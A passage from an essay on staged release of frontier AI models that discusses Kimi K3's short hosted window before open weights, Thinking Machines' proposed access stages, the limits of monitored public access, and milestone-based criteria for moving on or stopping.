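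Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, used a much shorter stage. It opened hosted access on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is long enough for outsiders to run standard tests through the API, find common ways around the safeguards and notice blatant abuse, but hardly long enough to repair anything. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders given a model eleven days early would have about a 7% chance of being ready in time. Defenders had no head start with Kimi K3, because attackers could use the hosted version from the same day. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The eleven days could still have been worthwhile, but only if Moonshot was prepared to postpone the weights because of what it found.

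### Thinking Machines' proposed path

Thinking Machines has proposed a longer path for models stronger than Inkling. It would give hosted access first to a limited group, then to the general public with monitoring. Next, it would let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and it might eventually release the weights. The company already sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor the fine-tuning step. The step is still useful, because customers can adapt the model while the company can watch for abuse and cut off access.

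| Who gets access | What they can do with it | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders, hosted | Find and repair weaknesses | How quickly real organisations can fix what the model finds |
| Vetted defenders, with fine-tuning | Build specialised tools that find flaws or block misuse | Whether the model improves defences in practice |
| Vetted safety researchers, with access to the model's internals | Study how its safeguards fail | How dangerous it is once someone removes them |
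| The public, hosted and monitored | Ordinary work | Which kinds of misuse people attempt |

The company says these stages are not a fixed sequence that automatically ends in open weights. A model it holds back now might become safe to publish later, as defences improve. It also recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every time it widens access, it lets in more people who might misuse them.

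Monitored public access has a weakness that the proposal doesn't resolve. People who know that a company can read their requests may make their most harmful ones elsewhere, or wait for the weights. If the developer sees a lot of serious misuse during this stage, it has strong evidence against publishing. Very little misuse may mean that the model is harmless or that the monitoring worked, and publishing the weights would remove the monitoring. Tests on a version without safeguards are better evidence about the open model than months of little misuse on the hosted one.

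Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided when to move forward or stop, how to treat uncertain results, or how to measure whether defences are ready. The treatment of uncertain results may be the hardest of these to settle, because most results will be uncertain. "The most open option the evidence supports" could mean publishing unless tests show a danger, or withholding until they show there is none. These two interpretations would often lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

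### What makes a stage more than a delay

Before a stage begins, the developer should write down the question it is meant to answer, the evidence that would justify moving on, and the results that would make it stop. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the plan might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

| Stage | Question | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Can they repair flaws as fast as the model finds them? | They have installed tested fixes for 80% of the serious flaws | The backlog is still growing after three months, or a recipient leaks access |
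| Hosted access for everyone | Who misuses the model, and how? | Outside testers find that the version without safeguards adds little to existing open models | Investigators trace a serious attack to the model |
| Open weights | None, since the developer can't go back | | |

Commey similarly recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested fixes, coverage of widely used free software, and help for organisations that couldn't install the fixes on their own. A fixed end date could arrive before anything has been repaired.

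But EFF and Hugh Zhang had good reason to want a date, because without one a developer can describe permanent secrecy as a stage, and a company that sells hosted access would profit from doing so. The developer can set a date for the decision instead of the release. On that day it either moves to the next stage or publishes its reasons for not doing so. People waiting for the weights can then hold the developer to that commitment, but it doesn't have to release a model that has just failed a test.

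Somebody other than the developer should help choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this. A board might think of uses the developer has overlooked, and testers could criticise the model without risking their access. The board would have to work quickly, though, because taking six months to approve a list of hospitals would use up most of the window.

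The plan should also cover what happens after a refusal. Repeated reviews of the same harmful release make a mistaken approval more likely, so the developer should reopen the question only when something relevant has changed. Commey's list of such changes includes new foreign weights and lower running costs, which could make withholding pointless. It also includes evidence that people are removing a model's safeguards and a failure to deliver promised protections, which could make publishing more dangerous.
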